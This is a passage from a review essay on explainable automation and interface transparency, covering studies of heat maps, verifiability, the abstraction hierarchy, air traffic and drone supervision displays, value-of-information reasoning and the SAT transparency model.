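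A *spurious correlation* occurs when a feature appears with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. If most X-rays of arthritic knees come from one hospital, for example, a model may learn to recognise the hospital's tag instead of the arthritis. To create such faults, Adebayo and colleagues added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved into the class trained with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

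The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. Concept scores measure how much the model depends on a concept that the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most affected an output. When the researchers knew which signal to look for, heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not use it, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that does not exist.

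They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, with hint |
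|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools works without a hint, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. The medians suggest a slightly better result for heat maps and concept scores. Even without a hint, people with either tool rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. But their median rating for the faulty model was still 3, the middle of the scale, and the ratings do not show whether anyone had noticed the spurious signal.

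Only people given both concept scores and a hint rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures whether the model depends on a chosen concept, such as the tag, so the user has to think of the tag first. The Lion Air crew had a similar problem, since no reading could lead them to a component that was not on their list.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown spurious correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones. Such comparisons can reveal differences. For three of the four heat-map methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested on hand X-rays, the faulty and sound models' maps of X-rays without the tag had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. But an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison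 and may mistake its maps for normal ones.

### Blame

People who cannot find a fault may still decide who is to blame for it. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes an experiment from *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) on robots that behaved unexpectedly. When a robot was transparent about why it had done so, people blamed others less, and the effect was greater when the robot was more autonomous. Lyons also reports that people blamed the robot more.

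This change in blame is an improvement only if the blame moves to what caused the fault, and Lyons does not report whether it did. Suppose the milk robot explains that it stopped because it could not see the carton. The owner may blame its camera and forget to ask her father whether he moved the cereal box. On the Lion Air aircraft, a perfectly clear account of what MCAS was doing would have drawn attention to the software, but investigators would still have had to trace the bad reading to the mis-calibrated sensor.

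### Whether a person can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) judges explanations by whether they help achieve *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It argues that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

The main example is a maze. Someone has to say whether there is a way through, and an AI answers yes. Without an explanation, she must either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may have a solution even if the highlighted path is bad.

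Whether an explanation lets people check an AI's answer depends partly on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A path to the exit it chose does not show that the answer is correct, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, highlighted text lets a reader confirm where Einstein was born, if the source is reliable, but highlighting the cheerful sentences in a film review does not confirm that the critic liked the film, because the verdict may come in the last line.

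When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person recognises every right answer and solves the rest herself with accuracy s, then

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)s

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This assumes that she never misjudges the AI's answers and does as well on the cases it gets wrong as on other cases.

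Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks from 25 papers. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation did not allow verification in the other 24, and the team did better than either alone in only three of them. In those three, the team also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

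The pattern may be too neat, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after seeing the results. A stronger test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments. Research on human groups gives the argument some independent support. In experiments that Fok and Weld recount, groups needed only one member with the right answer to solve a mathematical problem, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others.

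Being able to check an aid's reasoning may not be enough for an operator to catch its mistakes, because she also has to make the check and recognise any error it reveals. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment could check the aid's reasoning against the map, but still accepted about as much wrong advice as before.

### Where the argument stops

The argument explains part of the apartment results. The multipliers let people verify the model's arithmetic but not the price of the apartment, so they should not have improved the estimates. But the argument does not explain why the multipliers made some estimates worse. It also does not explain the effect of the warning, which contained no information about the right price and only directed people's attention to the layout.

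A placebic explanation gives people nothing to verify, so it should not improve their decisions. This argument does not cover trust, which Eiband and colleagues measured. It applies even less to the apologising robot, because people could see the egg it dropped, or to blame, where people may have no recommendation to accept or reject.

The bail model and the image classifiers are more serious exceptions, because Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their claim. For an isolated decision, they consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation is *faithful*, or accurate about how the model reached its output. A maze path that works is useful even if the AI found it some other way. But faithfulness is essential to someone looking for a fault in the model. The misleading explanations of the bail model matched nearly all its outputs, and students approved it, though they would have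 rejected it if they had known how it worked.

Verification also requires a specific claim to check. A recommendation provides one, such as that a path exists or that an apartment costs a certain amount. An engineer looking for an unknown fault has to think of possible faults herself, and the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly could not. Fok and Weld's argument is therefore a good guide to what an operator needs when deciding whether to accept one output, but it applies to diagnosis only after the engineer has a particular fault in mind.

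### Benefits that one decision does not show

An explanation that doesn't improve the current decision may still improve later ones. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better model of an AI's capabilities over time. This may have happened in a pilot for the third apartment experiment, where people who had been using the clear two-feature model began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, which suggests that they had learned its rule. Knowing the rule would help them anticipate the model's predictions, but they may also have learned its mistake about bathrooms.

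Fairness is another benefit that may not be visible in a single case. The bail model was right about 83% of defendants in the test data, and a judge who checked one correct prediction would have found nothing wrong. The students who saw its rules still rejected it because of what it based its predictions on. Only a faithful explanation of the whole model could have given them that reason.

Fok and Weld also mention cases in which regulations require a human to make the decision even though the AI is more accurate. Explanations tend to make people trust the AI's recommendations, so they could bring the person's accuracy closer to the AI's, but this weakens accountability. If the explanation works by persuasion, one with no real information could work just as well, and the person responsible for the decision would be approving something she had not checked.

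An auditor or accident investigator needs to know what the system received and how it produced its output. She isn't deciding whether to accept a recommendation, so she doesn't need to be persuaded. An explanation that misdescribes how the system reached its output can mislead her even when it matches every output on record.

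## Choosing the level of abstraction

A designer has to decide how abstract a display should be, and whether it should connect abstract descriptions to concrete ones. For example, "the robot is fetching the milk" and "each finger of the gripper is pressing with 20 newtons" can both be true at once. Someone waiting for breakfast wants the first description, while a repairer may need the second.

### Five levels from purpose to parts

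Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied how people control industrial plants, devised the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes a work system at five levels. Each level covers the whole system, but in different terms.

| Level | What it describes | In the milk robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Bringing the milk to whoever asked for it |
| Abstract function | The laws and principles that govern it | Friction has to hold the carton up against gravity |
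| Generalised function | Processes and flows of information | Finding, gripping and carrying the carton |
| Physical function | What groups of components do | The motor closes the gripper's fingers |
| Physical form | The condition, shape and location of things | The finger pads are worn, or the carton is wet |

The hierarchy describes how the system works but not who does the work, so it is the same whether a person or a program is in charge. A *means-ends link* connects items on different levels. Following a link down answers "how?", and following it up answers "why?".

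Suppose the carton keeps slipping out of the robot's grip. The owner starts from the missing milk and asks how the robot holds a carton at all. Friction at the two fingers has to be at least equal to the carton's weight:

2μN ≥ mg

N is the force each finger applies, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the carton's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A full carton of 1.06 kilograms weighs about 10.4 newtons. If each finger presses with 20 newtons and μ is 0.4, the fingers can hold up to 16 newtons. If condensation on the carton halves μ, they can hold only 8 newtons, and the carton slips.

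She then asks how the robot produces its grip. The gripping process ran, the motor pressed with its usual 20 newtons, and the carton is wet. Every part of the robot is working normally, so a status light for each component would have shown green and not helped her find the cause. She found it by comparing the grip with the weight it had to hold.

A repairer often works in the other direction. If he finds a worn finger pad, he can ask why it matters. The pad provides friction, friction holds the carton, and the robot can't deliver a carton it has dropped. A scratch on the casing has no such connection to the robot's purpose, so he can ignore it.

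### What diagnosis and reliance need from the hierarchy

Operators usually need links between levels to diagnose a fault because they notice the problem at one level and have to repair it at another. Missing milk, for example, is a failure at the level of purpose, while a wet carton is a problem at the level of physical form. If the owner sees only the robot's goals, she knows that it has failed but not where to look for the cause. If she sees only readings from its parts, she doesn't know which ones matter. Some faults, such as a black camera image, are obvious at one level and don't require these links.

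To decide whether to rely on the robot tomorrow, she may need to know only its goals, limits and expected results, such as its success rate on light mornings. Knowing how it turns an image into motor commands would probably not change her decision.

But sometimes an operator has to judge a single output that may rest on wrong data. She has to detect any fault before she can decide whether to rely on the output, and she needs the links to do that. Researchers have studied this situation in air traffic control.

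### A safe area that does not exist

Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed *ecological interface design*, a method for displaying the abstraction hierarchy on a screen. The designer draws the constraints on the work and the relations between them, so that operators can see which actions are possible. A common worry is that operators will keep trusting the display when its data are wrong. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this in an experiment published in 2017.

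Controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart (all distances below are in nautical miles). The Delft researchers use a *solution space diagram*, which shows the safe headings and speeds for one selected aircraft. It is a ring around the aircraft on the radar screen, where direction represents heading and distance from the centre represents speed. Each neighbouring aircraft adds a triangle to the ring. If the tip of the selected aircraft's speed arrow lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft are on course to come too close, and the controller must move the tip to a clear part of the ring.

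The triangles belong to the level of abstract function, while the aircraft symbols on the radar screen belong to the lower levels. Each triangle points roughly towards its aircraft and is wider when that aircraft is nearer. From the geometry, half of its angle is

α = arcsin(5 / d)

where d is the distance between the two aircraft. This gives 30 degrees at 10 miles and about 7 degrees at 40.

The radar screen showed aircraft positions from radar, but the program drew the diagram's triangles from positions that the aircraft broadcast through a system called ADS-B. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 miles in these reports. Delayed or missed messages often put an aircraft behind its true position, so its triangle points to where it used to be.

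Suppose the neighbour is 20 miles due north and flying east, and its reported position is 7.5 miles too far west. The table shows the result for different directions of the selected aircraft's motion relative to its neighbour.

| Direction of relative motion | On the diagram | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 34° to 14.5° west of north | Conflict | Safe |
| 14.5° to 7° west of north | Conflict | Conflict |
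| 7° west to 14.5° east of north | Safe | Conflict |

The last row is the false safe area. If the automation works from the same reports, it can recommend a course straight into that area, and the diagram will seem to confirm the advice.

A controller can catch the error by noticing that the triangle does not point to its aircraft on the radar screen. This gets harder with distance. At 50 miles, the same error would turn the triangle by less than 9 degrees, and the researchers judged that people could not see the error beyond that distance. It is also harder in heavy traffic, where triangles overlap and the controller may not know which aircraft each one belongs to.

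The researchers therefore made the links explicit for some participants. When these participants clicked on a triangle, the program highlighted its aircraft, and when they moved the mouse over an aircraft, the program highlighted its triangle. The other participants had to match triangles to aircraft by shape and direction.

### Diagnosis in orderly and disorderly traffic

The sixteen participants were students and staff at Delft who already knew the diagram, but none had worked as a controller. Only eight of them had the explicit links. They supervised about 11 simulated aircraft at a time and received advice on how to avoid conflicts or send aircraft to their exit points. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation before the system would carry it out automatically. The researchers had written the advice in advance but told participants that a computer generated it.

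Each participant completed four main scenarios, one for each combination of low or high traffic complexity and fault or no fault. Aircraft flew in orderly streams that crossed near the centre when complexity was low, and on routes that crossed all over the area when it was high. In the scenarios with a fault, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position, and three of the four recommendations were wrong. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the participant found the aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind.

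| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | No significant difference | More with explicit links (p = 0.046) |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time to respond, with a fault | Longer with explicit links (p = 0.046) | No significant difference |
| Diagrams opened, with a fault | More with explicit links (p = 0.035) | No significant difference |

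Explicit links would plausibly help most in disorderly traffic, because in an orderly stream a displaced triangle stands out from its neighbours even without them. But the evidence is weak. The published test statistic corresponds to a difference of four people between the two groups of eight. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives p = 0.12 for that difference.

Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions either. Both groups accepted much of the wrong advice, and only three people rejected nearly all of it. Two of the three had the explicit links and had worked out that clicking first on the triangles near the recommended course left only a few aircraft to check. Most others in their group moved the mouse over one aircraft after another. The researchers had deliberately not taught the faster method, so training might have made the links more useful.

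Some participants noticed a problem but mistakenly thought that the reported position was off to one side of the aircraft's path, which would make the triangle too wide or too narrow. They concluded that the advice was inefficient rather than wrong, so they accepted it and adjusted the course. Because the real error remained, they had to correct the course again later.

### Taking control with or without a fault

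The researchers expected participants to check each recommendation and step in when it was wrong. Only six people worked this way. The other ten tried to get as many aircraft as possible under their own control, whether or not there was a fault.

Participants could steer an aircraft in the simulator only after it had received advice and they had pressed a button to accept or reject that advice. Either button unlocked the aircraft, and many participants pressed one just to gain control and then flew as they liked. Accepting the advice did not show that they believed it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the links made reliance more appropriate.

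The researchers suggest that the links encouraged people to take control by revealing solutions other than the one advised. In low-complexity traffic, people with the links did agree less with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. But the links cannot be the whole explanation because, judging by the participants' numbers, four of the eight people without them also took control, compared with six of the eight who had them. The simulator's rules probably contributed, and the scripted advice, which ignored how each person preferred to solve a conflict, may have too.

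Taking control can be the right choice, since a person may see a better route than the automation does. But participants gave about 55% more commands than necessary in the scenarios without a fault, and about 20% more in those with one. An operator might have time for the extra commands when supervising 11 aircraft, but would not with hundreds of drones. A diagram that shows every safe option may therefore be more useful to a person who has to find a solution than to one who only has to approve it.

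### Different displays for detection and diagnosis

The Delft experiment did not test whether links help people notice a fault. Burns (2000), in *Putting It All Together*, measured detection and diagnosis separately with a simulated power plant. The experiment compared three displays that followed the abstraction hierarchy but arranged linked items differently. Linked items could be close in space (near each other on the screen) and close in time (seen together or in quick succession).

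| Linked items close in space | Linked items close in time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fastest detection |
| No | Yes | Best at neither task |
| Yes | Yes | Fastest and most accurate diagnosis |

The most integrated display showed how the data were related, though it contained no more data than the others. Seeing these relationships helps someone work out what caused a strange reading. To notice that reading, an operator may need only one value and what it should be, and the related values around it may slow her down. This explanation would account for both results, but the experiment did not establish it.

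A designer could use a sparse display for monitoring that opens into an integrated one when something looks wrong. Burns compared three fixed designs, so it is unclear how much time operators would lose switching between displays.

Two other experiments support showing links to help people find faults in industrial plants. Ham and Yoon compared three ecological displays for the cooling system of a nuclear plant. Operators did significantly better when the display showed the links between the plant's processes and the physical principles behind them. Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with few or many sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and many sensors. This makes sense because a designer can't show how two quantities are related if the plant measures only one of them.

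### User, type of robot and purpose

The participants in these experiments had the training to use the links. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that the right level of abstraction depends on the user, the type of robot and its purpose. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

The researchers expect non-specialist users to prefer an overview, such as a bar that shows how much of a task is complete, and developers to want the robot's current actions and sensor readings. They cite a study by Tullio and colleagues in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered technical inputs such as sensor readings, but could understand basic ideas about machine learning. A simple account for non-specialists can therefore still explain how the system reasons.

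Theodorou and colleagues suggest more abstraction for a group of robots than for a single robot, perhaps showing the whole group as one unit with average values. This may be enough to judge how the job is going, but averages can hide a fault. If 19 robots have 80% of their charge and the twentieth has none, the average is 76%, and the fleet looks healthy. Also showing the lowest value, with a link to that robot, would reveal the problem without displaying all 20 readings.

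As for purpose, they argue that a military robot should display and record as much as possible, because its work is dangerous and its user is probably a professional. A robotic receptionist could give a simplified overview. But a care robot can also do serious harm, and its user may be an elderly patient with no technical training. Designers can decide separately what a robot records and what it displays, so the care robot could keep a detailed record for the repairer and show the patient very little.

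ABOD3, an editor that Theodorou and colleagues are developing, serves both kinds of user. It draws the robot's plan as a graph whose elements light up as the robot uses them, and users can hide the branches they don't need. In experiments with an early version, untrained observers formed a more accurate idea of a robot's behaviour when they could see this display. The researchers also found it useful for debugging the robot's plans, but they do not report measuring whether observers could use it to find a fault.

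### Operational, domain and engineering transparency

*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) proposes a more detailed division, developed for software that plans drone routes around an airport. The categories take their order from the abstraction hierarchy but are organised around the software's proposed solution. Borst also worked on the 2017 experiment with the position error.

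| Kind of transparency | What it discloses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | The solution, its purpose and its expected results | The new route, and how close the drone will come to an aircraft |
| Domain | The constraints on any solution | Separation rules, wind, and how far the battery will take the drone |
| Engineering | How the algorithm found the solution | Routes it considered, the cost of each, and a replay of the search |

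Domain transparency connects the other two, because the same limits explain why the route looks as it does and why the algorithm searched only certain areas.

Zou and Borst suggest that operators could work through these categories when the software fails to find a new route. The predicted results of the old route might show that a crewed aircraft has entered the area, which explains why the drone had to change course. The constraints might show a strong headwind or a weak battery. If neither explains the failure, the operator can look at the search itself. An algorithm that divides the map into 500-metre squares, for example, may miss a 400-metre-wide corridor that is the only way past the aircraft. The remedies also differ, since an operator can wait for the wind to drop but may need a developer to change the size of the squares.

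This procedure is an untested proposal, and it has a gap. Zou and Borst list twenty items to disclose, but none covers where the position data came from or whether two sources agree. If an error in an aircraft's position made an area look safe and a drone's route passed through it, an operator could follow the list down to the route search, find the search sound, and still not discover the error. Rasmussen's hierarchy goes further down, to the physical parts, including the sensors.

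### What controllers and drone specialists prefer

Zou and Borst asked 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone specialists, such as pilots and engineers, to rate how useful the twenty items would be for supervising the software. The participants read about three situations: a single drone in conflict with an aircraft, several drones at once, and a case in which the software found no route. They rated written descriptions first and then pictures of possible displays, but the pictures did not cover the case with no route.

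Both groups rated operational information as more useful than engineering information (p < 0.01 in each). *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, an earlier Delft paper that also surveyed 12 controllers and 12 drone specialists, found no significant difference between the groups and suggested that one design could suit both. A survey with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. In the 2026 paper, more than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings, while the drone specialists preferred to keep the option of seeing them. The drone specialists were also more interested in the probability that two aircraft would come too close, whereas one controller objected that controllers do not work with probabilities.

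Participants also grouped the items they thought belonged together. Their groups resembled the Delft division, except that both professions placed the system's goals with its internal workings. Zou and Borst count goals as operational information but note that the algorithm's costs should follow from its goals, so the participants' choice is reasonable. A designer may want to let operators reach the costs directly from the goals.

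### Why a preference does not show what helps in a fault

Zou and Borst conclude that operators want more engineering information when automation fails. The ratings are broadly consistent with this, but the statistical support is limited. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure situation than in the one with several drones, but not significantly higher than in the one with a single drone. The drone specialists' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between situations.

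Even a strong preference would not show which information helps people diagnose a fault, because the participants only imagined a failure and predicted what they would find useful. Such judgements can be unreliable. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, people were about equally satisfied with messages that differed greatly in how well they helped solve a problem. Zou and Borst acknowledge that their participants did not use the displays in simulated operations, and plan experiments in which people will.

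The failure in the survey was also obvious, because the software found no route. When the software calculates a route from a wrong position, the operator has no reason to ask for engineering information. She may also not think to ask whether two sources of position data agree. The survey could not measure a preference for that information because it was not among the twenty items.

The ratings are more useful for deciding what to show by default. Controllers often have little time, and they may ignore a display full of items they consider useless. Zou and Borst describe a European project in which controllers preferred to see only the proposed solution for this reason. They thought explanations would be most useful in training, and the display should keep them hidden but available during normal work. In another project, controllers more readily accepted advice that matched their own way of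 working than advice with more transparency. This is relevant to the participants who took over aircraft in the 2017 experiment, since a designer who wants people to accept good advice may achieve more by fitting it to the person than by explaining it.

### Short reasons first and details on request

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a prototype assistant that discloses information in this way. CODA can take over routine tasks when it predicts that a controller will be busy, but leaves the separation of aircraft to her. When it proposes to take over a task, it names the task, gives a short reason, such as high predicted traffic, and shows what will happen next and how she can refuse. She can open a panel for more detail.

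The researchers developed the design in workshops with eight expert controllers and several students. The controllers complained that they could not see what CODA was doing and asked to be able to look up what each task code meant. They also wanted a symbol on the radar screen next to any value that CODA had changed. The symbol could help with diagnosis, because a controller who noticed a strange value would know at once that it came from the assistant. The workshops produced design requirements, but Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether the symbol or the short reasons help anyone find a fault.

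The reasons CODA gives don't include how it arrives at its predictions. If a bad data feed led it to predict heavy traffic, the controller would see the same reason as if the traffic were really coming. That reason may be enough for her, because she can look at the radar screen and take the task back. The technician who has to repair the feed needs to see the data behind the prediction.

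## When further detail adds nothing

CODA's controller and the technician who repairs its data feed should each stop reading when nothing more on the screen could change what they do. Decision theorists describe this in terms of the *value of information*, which a designer can estimate for each line of a display.

### What a line of detail is worth

The value of a detail is the expected result of the operator's best action after reading it, minus the expected result of her best action without it, minus the cost of reading:

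V = Eₓ[maxₐ E[U(a, s) | x]] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)] − c

U(a, s) is the result of action a when the true cause is s, x is what the detail shows, and c is the burden of reading it. E is a probability-weighted average, and maxₐ means the operator picks the action with the best average result. She has to average over x because she doesn't know what the detail will show until she reads it.

Suppose the milk robot's gripper doesn't close, either because a plug in its wrist has come loose (70% likely) or because something has jammed a finger (30%). Each cause has its own repair, and starting with the wrong one wastes ten minutes. Without more information, the owner should try the plug first. She will be wrong 30% of the time, so she wastes three minutes on average. If the screen also has a line showing whether the motor is receiving power, she knows which repair to make and saves those three minutes,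 so the line is worth reading if it takes less time than that.

Another line might show whether the plug came loose because of vibration or because the cable is too tight. She pushes the plug back in either way, so the line saves her no time, and if it takes 20 seconds to read, its value is minus 20 seconds.

A detail can remove uncertainty and still be useless. Suppose the line about the plug and the finger is sometimes wrong, equally often for both causes:

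| How often the line is right | Average waste after reading it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70% | 3 minutes | None |

A line that is right 70% of the time removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. But when it gives the finger as the cause, the two causes only become equally likely, so the owner might as well start with the plug, as she would have without the line. The value of information is therefore a stricter test than the number of bits, used earlier to compare messages about the failed action, its context and its history.

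Two details can also be useful only together. The two elbow readings, for example, reveal a faulty sensor only when the owner compares them, so a designer who tested each reading separately would leave out both.

### Repair, advice and investigation

For this morning's repair, the owner can stop reading when all the remaining causes call for the same remedy.

When she has to accept or reject one piece of advice, she can often stop sooner. Suppose the robot reports that the milk has run out and advises her to buy more, and its advice is right 90% of the time. A needless trip to the shop takes 20 minutes. If she ignores good advice, she has to borrow milk from a neighbour, which takes five. Accepting the advice wastes two minutes on average (0.1 × 20) and rejecting it wastes 4.5 (0.9 × 5), so she should accept. A photograph of the shelf would settle the question and save those two minutes.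 If it shows a carton, she can stay at home without knowing whether the robot missed it because of a dirty lens or because its software took it for juice.

The photograph is less useful when mistakes waste little time. If a needless trip took only one minute, looking at the photograph would save six seconds on average, which is hardly longer than it takes to look.

A later investigation has to go further than either. Suppose a repairer wants to keep the plug from coming loose again. If the cable is too tight, he has to reroute it, which takes 20 minutes. If vibration is the cause, he has to fit a bracket, which takes 30. The two causes are equally likely, and another breakdown would take up ten minutes. Without more information, his best plan is to reroute the cable and wait to see if the plug comes loose again. This takes 40 minutes on average, because he spends 20 on the cable and has a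 50% chance of spending another 40 on a breakdown and the bracket. If the robot's record shows the cause, the average falls to 25 minutes. The line in the record that didn't help the owner in the morning therefore saves the repairer an average of 15 minutes.

Investigators often can't tell in advance what they will need to learn from a record, so nobody can calculate the value of each entry beforehand. But c in the formula is the effort of reading, and a stored detail takes none of the operator's attention while it goes unread.

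### Putnam's peg

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam described an explanation that gets worse as it gets more detailed. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each one inch across. A square peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole but its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole.

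In principle, a physicist could instead describe every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that no path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam considered this a terrible explanation, or no explanation at all, because it buries the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. It would also apply only to this peg, while the geometric explanation applies to any rigid peg of the same size, whether wood or steel.

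Even if the calculation explains the result, it is inconvenient for an operator, who has to find the relevant facts before she can use them. Which facts are relevant also depends on her question. If a wooden peg sticks in the square hole on a damp day, she needs to know that wood swells, which the geometric explanation leaves out. Similarly, in the abstraction hierarchy, a carton being wet matters only to someone asking why it slipped.

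What the listener already knows also matters. Chen, Li and colleagues model an explainer who considers the listener's current beliefs and changes them in the way that most improves the listener's future results. They report that the model can reproduce people's explanations of plans in a wide variety of scenarios. This is evidence about how people explain things to each other, but it doesn't show that a display built on the same principle would help an operator.

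### Where the rule fails

The calculation covers only the causes someone has listed. Skraaning and colleagues write that Boeing's design wrongly presumed MCAS to be fail-safe. If a designer gives a fault a probability of zero, a line that would reveal it has a calculated value of zero, however much it would have helped the crew. Bainbridge (1983) describes process plants where designers automate normal operation and expect a person to take over in abnormal conditions, so the operator is most needed in the situations designers are least able to predict. A designer can reserve some probability for unforeseen causes and show a few basic measurements that don't depend on any particular diagnosis, but there is no sound way to calculate their value.

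The rule also undervalues learning if it counts only the present decision. Suppose the owner spends 20 seconds reading why the robot needs light, and this saves her a minute on each of five later mornings. The explanation is worth reading even if it changes nothing today. Operators also need time to understand what a plant is doing, and those who control one by hand sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this before they take over.

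Finally, the formula assumes that people use information perfectly. An ideal reader is never worse off for receiving a detail that takes no effort to read, because she can ignore it. But extra detail can make real people perform worse. For example, people who could see a clear model of apartment prices corrected its mistakes less than people who could not. Designers therefore have to consider distraction and misunderstanding as well as reading time, and measure these effects by experiment.

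### The three levels of the SAT model

Most experiments on the amount of transparency use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which came out of a US defence laboratory in 2014. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The SAT model has a level of disclosure for each of these:

| Level | What the system discloses | Example from the milk robot |
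|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | It is going to the table for the milk |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | It is going round the sofa because a chair blocks the short way |
| 3 | Predicted results, their likelihood and the uncertainty | It will probably arrive in 40 seconds, but may not be able to grip a wet carton |

The levels classify information by kind but don't define when a designer should stop adding detail. According to the paper that proposed the model, an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its predicted result, without the reasons.

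*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies that compared three or four levels of transparency. In one, participants directed unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. When the agent gave its reasons, correct acceptance of its advice rose by 11%, to 87%. When it also disclosed its uncertainty, the figure was 89%, which was not a significant improvement.

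Further detail lowered performance in two of the five studies. In one of these, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. At the lowest level of detail, the agent gave only the recommendation. At the middle level it added a reason, such as dense fog, and at the highest it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. Someone who doesn't know how fast fog clears can't tell whether an hour-old report is still true, so the extra fact may have raised a doubt they couldn't settle. The harm did not appear on every measure, since the combined rate of correct acceptances and rejections did not differ between the middle and highest levels. In a companion experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. This is consistent with the value of information, because a reason is less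 useful to someone who can already see the fog.

Other results conflict. In one study, trust rose only when the agent disclosed its uncertainty, while in another it rose when the agent gave its reasons but not when it added its uncertainty. These results are hard to compare partly because the studies changed the kind of information along with the amount. At the step after reasons, three studies added predicted results, one added uncertainty, and the convoy study added the age of the report. A drop at that step may therefore be due to the kind of information added rather than the amount.

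Skraaning and colleagues also found a mixed record when they reviewed the experiments for Idaho National Laboratory:

| Outcome | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes better, but not consistently from level to level |
| Workload | Mostly no significant change |
| Trust | Clearly higher in some experiments, only in parts of the data in another |
| Situation awareness | Few measurements, with weak effects or none |

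(They call the effects on situation awareness small but give η², the share of the variation that transparency accounts for, as 0.6 to 0.7. That would be enormous, so they probably meant 0.06 to 0.07.)

The review concludes that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. Even in the laboratory that developed the model, designers expressed its levels in different ways, and some displays put information from one level into another. The review also calls for a control condition with no transparency, to test whether the lowest level helps at all. Its agreement with Bhaskara's review is not independent confirmation, because the two cover many of the same experiments.

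### More disclosure in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency on licensed crews in full-scope nuclear plant simulators. In the first two experiments, displays showed what small automatic devices were doing, such as controllers that regulate temperature and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but the researchers did not find the benefit.

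A lack of benefit does not imply harm, but the Idaho review, which both researchers co-wrote, cites a 2009 experiment from their paper as showing that transparency may overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. This is probably the paper's third experiment. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the 2009 study's setup. The automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. They were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, which makes it harder to tell what effect the transparency displays had.

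The experiments may have produced different results because of what operators could do with the information. If a valve doesn't open because an interlock is blocking it, an operator who can see the interlock won't waste time looking for a broken valve. A separate display of procedure steps may mostly repeat what she can see from the plant itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's analysis of the 2009 data gives this explanation some support. They expected operators to lose track of the plant and perform worse, but did not find this decline. If crews could follow the plant anyway, the extra display would have added little. The experiments did not test this explanation.

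### When more detail lowers trust but improves understanding

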